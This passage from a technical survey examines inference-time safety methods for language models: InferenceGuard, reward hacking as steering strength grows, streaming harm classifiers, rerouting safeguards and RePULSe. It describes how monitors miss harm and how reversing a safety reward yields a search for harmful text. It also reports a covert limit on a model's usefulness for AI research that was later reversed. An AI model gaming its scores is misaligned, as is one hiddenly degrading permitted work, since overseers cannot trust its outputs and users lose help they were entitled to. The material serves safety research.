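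*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers the strongest guarantee in this literature. Its method, InferenceGuard, adds up a safety cost as the model writes and requires the total to stay within a limit. The costs cannot be negative, so once a partial text exceeds the limit, no continuation can bring it back under. A sampler could therefore give that text zero weight without removing anything from the target distribution.

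The guarantee holds because any text that uses up its budget has an infinite cost. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a text would make the average cost of a policy for generating text infinite. So if the best possible policy has a finite average cost, it stays within the budget with probability one ("almost surely").

The theorem takes the cost function as given, so it still holds when that function misses a kind of harm. It also assumes that the system has found the optimal policy and that this policy can always stay within the budget. InferenceGuard doesn't compute the optimal policy. It replaces the infinite cost with a large number and trains a small network to predict whether a partial text will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. Then a beam search keeps the blocks of text with the best predictions. If the network wrongly predicts from the opening of every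 safe answer that it will exceed the budget, the search discards all the safe answers.

With InferenceGuard, 91.04% of answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts stayed within the budget when the base model was Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training. The other 9% show how far the practical system falls short of the theorem. With Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training, all the answers stayed within the budget, but even with no failures on 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 1,100. The same cost model defined safety for the search and scored the answers, so these percentages measure how well InferenceGuard satisfied that model, not how often people would have found the answers harmful.

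Ji and colleagues report that the highest total costs ended up just under the budget, as their theory predicts. A search for the most helpful answer within a limit will go right up to the limit if that makes the answer more helpful. Its answers therefore collect near the boundary, where a small error in the cost model can make an unsafe answer look acceptable. Setting the budget below the true limit would reduce this risk but make the answers somewhat less helpful.

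The comparison also shows that a safe answer can be nearly useless. One of the competing methods, ARGS, stayed within the budget mostly by giving very short answers. Any constraint that adds up penalties over a text favours short answers. Conditioning on safety alone doesn't select for usefulness, so that has to come from the base model. If most of the base model's safe answers to a prompt are refusals, most samples from σ will be refusals too.

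### Steering harder with a flawed score

A graded score tempts developers to increase β until the output looks safe enough. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are useless and score 0, 10% are good and score 1, and 1% are harmful but so persuasive that they score 2. A perfect sampler for the target p × exp(β r) would return these answers in the following percentages:

| β | Useless | Good | Harmful |
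|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| 2.2 | 34 | 35 | 31 |
| 3 | 13 | 29 | 58 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 | 93 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, but the share of good answers peaks near β = 2.2.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this shape is typical. As the steering gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-N and, under mild conditions, exponentially weighted targets like the one above, so sampling the target more accurately does not prevent the decline. With the soft target, the average true reward rises as long as true reward and score are positively correlated among the sampled texts. In the example, useless and harmful answers are equally common at the peak, and the score is no longer correlated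 with quality.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows for steady improvement as well as reward hacking, although they speak of the "inevitability" of reward hacking. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the errors lie among the highest scores. In one of their experiments, the score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β still gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest score.

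The proposed remedy is to find the turning point in advance, using a set of texts with both the easily computed score and a trusted one. This worked in a second experiment, which used small reward models trained on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong. When a reward model's scores did not match the trusted score anywhere in the range, it was best not to steer at all. A developer who steers for safety would especially need trusted judgments of the highest-scoring texts, which are rare in ordinary samples.

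Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-N with a random number of samples. If scores are evenly spread, best-of-Poisson and the soft target with the same average score differ by at most 0.007 in their KL divergence from the base model. When only complete texts have scores and the steering is mild, a developer may therefore be able to get nearly the same distribution without SMC.

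Other remedies limit how much a high score can raise a text's weight. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a chi-square penalty and sample from the resulting target by a form of rejection sampling. Under this penalty, a text's weight grows in proportion to its score above a cutoff instead of exponentially. With a cutoff of zero in the example, 83% of the answers would be good and 17% harmful. They prove that their method doesn't get worse as N grows, and on school mathematics problems its accuracy held steady while that of best-of-N fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports steady improvement with N on the same kind of problems, also using a rule that discounts uncertain scores. These experiments measured whether answers were correct, and the same rules may work less well when the scoring errors concern harm.

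With a hard potential, adding particles brings the output closer to σ and never beyond it. But the developer still has to choose the score threshold, and a stricter one can have the same effect as a larger β. In the example, accepting scores of 1 or more gives 91% good answers, while accepting only scores of 2 gives no good answers.

### Text that users have already seen

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it. An SMC sampler can't always do this, because it chooses which particle to return only at the end. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait ten seconds to see the first word of a 500-token answer.

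A filter meant to block every flagged text has to hold back the whole text until the final check is complete, including when the text is a command that another program will carry out. The sampler could display the opening that all its particles share before the check, since the final answer will begin with it, and loss of ancestry, usually a defect, would make this possible sooner. But the filter could then no longer block the whole text, because the system can't withdraw what it has displayed. An answer might begin with a harmless explanation, turn dangerous halfway through, and fail the check after the user has read most of it.

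Developers who want to display text immediately use classifiers that check an answer as it is generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an open classifier with about 0.8 billion parameters that reads the prompt and the answer and computes a probability of harm after every token. It can compute all these probabilities in one pass over the text because each depends only on the tokens up to that point. The previous version wrote its verdict as text, and doing that after every token would multiply the computation. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reads the answer without generating any tokens.

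Text that looks safe so far may still become unsafe. The policy in *HaloGuard 2.0* counts an answer as unsafe if it first refuses and then complies, and the refusal may contain no sign of what follows. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) trains a monitor to look ahead. The monitor learns to score early tokens by the worst risk later in the text, whereas the optimal twist averages over possible continuations. The monitor anticipated harmful completions by 7 to 10 tokens on average. A system that displays text ten tokens late could therefore often stop before showing the harmful part, and the delay would be only a fifth of a second at the speed above. But 7 to 10 tokens is an average, so some harmful passages come with less warning. Dangerous instructions can also be spread over many sentences, and the user may have the most important ones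 by the time the monitor recognises them.

### Blocking, rerouting and silent steering

The safeguards that companies describe mostly block or redirect answers instead of resampling them. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. When they flag a request in certain areas, the system blocks it or passes it to a less capable Opus model. According to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer, and the rest of the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers also flag harmless requests and says it is working to make them more precise.

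*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the predecessor of the streaming classifier, describes choosing a response based on the kind of risk and the classifier's confidence. A system might automatically block a clear request for help with a cyberattack, but send an ambiguous request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a person.

When safe answers are rare, rerouting sends the prompt to a different model, whereas SMC keeps sampling from the same one. Even if 99% of the first model's answers to a prompt are harmful, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge may answer safely on its first attempt. Checking fewer answers also gives the classifier fewer chances to pass a harmful one by mistake. The drawback is that users whose harmless requests are rerouted get weaker answers.

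It is also visible, which steering by SMC is not. A user who receives a sample from σ sees an ordinary answer and cannot tell that the model would usually have written something else. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research when it released the model in June 2026, then reversed the policy after researchers and developers protested. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

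Unlike that safeguard, which deliberately made answers less useful, an SMC filter is meant to find a good answer that is also safe, but users face a similar difficulty. Someone who asks for a complete list of a drug's interactions needs to know whether the system has steered away from part of it. An SMC system could notify the user whenever its estimate of Z is low, since a low estimate indicates that the system discarded most of what the model tended to write.

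These measures can be combined. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes its classifiers as one layer of several, alongside training the model to decline dangerous requests and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards. In such a system, SMC could be used to answer borderline requests after a classifier has removed the prompts on which persistence is dangerous. If the layers fail on the same cases, for instance because the classifier and the twist were trained on the same data, they add less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

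### Training bad outputs away

Developers can also use a sampler before deployment to find rare harmful outputs and make them rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, a training method for this. Over a billion requests, a one-in-a-million failure still occurs about a thousand times. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble removing such failures because it learns from the model's own samples, which contain fewer failures as the model improves.

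RePULSe therefore trains a second model as a proposal for the target p × exp(−β r), which favours texts with low rewards. At each training step, it draws texts from this proposal, assigns them importance weights, and updates the first model to make them less likely. At the same time, ordinary reinforcement learning on the first model's samples keeps the average reward high. The target changes with the first model, so training keeps steering the proposal toward the failures that are currently most likely. RePULSe uses importance sampling on complete texts without resampling, and trains the proposal with a version of contrastive twist learning. The mass-covering objective matters because any kind of failure that the proposal never samples stays in the model.

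In a small experiment, the model wrote only two tokens after "This man is a", so the total probability of a list of offensive words could be computed exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

Larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens. For the same number of training samples, RePULSe achieved a better balance between average reward and the frequency of very low rewards, most clearly where very low rewards were already rare. It made half as many updates to the main model, since half of its samples came from the proposal. But ordinary reinforcement learning, with its full number of updates, did better when training was still far from finished. The experiments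 also used the training reward model to identify bad outputs, so the results don't show what happens to harms that this model fails to detect. It is also unclear whether the method works for today's large models, because if a model hardly ever produces a bad output, the proposal may have too few examples to learn from.

Where it works, this use of sampling avoids several of the difficulties above. Users don't wait for the extra computation, because it happens during training. Sampling errors are also less serious, because if the sampler misses a harmful text, the model is no worse than before and a later round may find it.

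Reversing the sign of the reward, or swapping 0 and 1 in a hard potential, turns any safety filter into a search for harmful text. A red team can use this search to estimate how often a model fails and to collect examples for a better classifier. In RePULSe, the search leaves behind a second model, the proposal, which the paper describes as "explicitly trained to be harmful". The experiments used models too weak to be dangerous, but the paper warns that a capable proposal could do significant damage if it were stolen or released. It adds that reinforcement learning with a reversed reward would produce a similar model, so the method creates little new risk in principle. A developer who uses RePULSe on a capable model would still need to guard the proposal as carefully as the model itself, or delete it when training ends.
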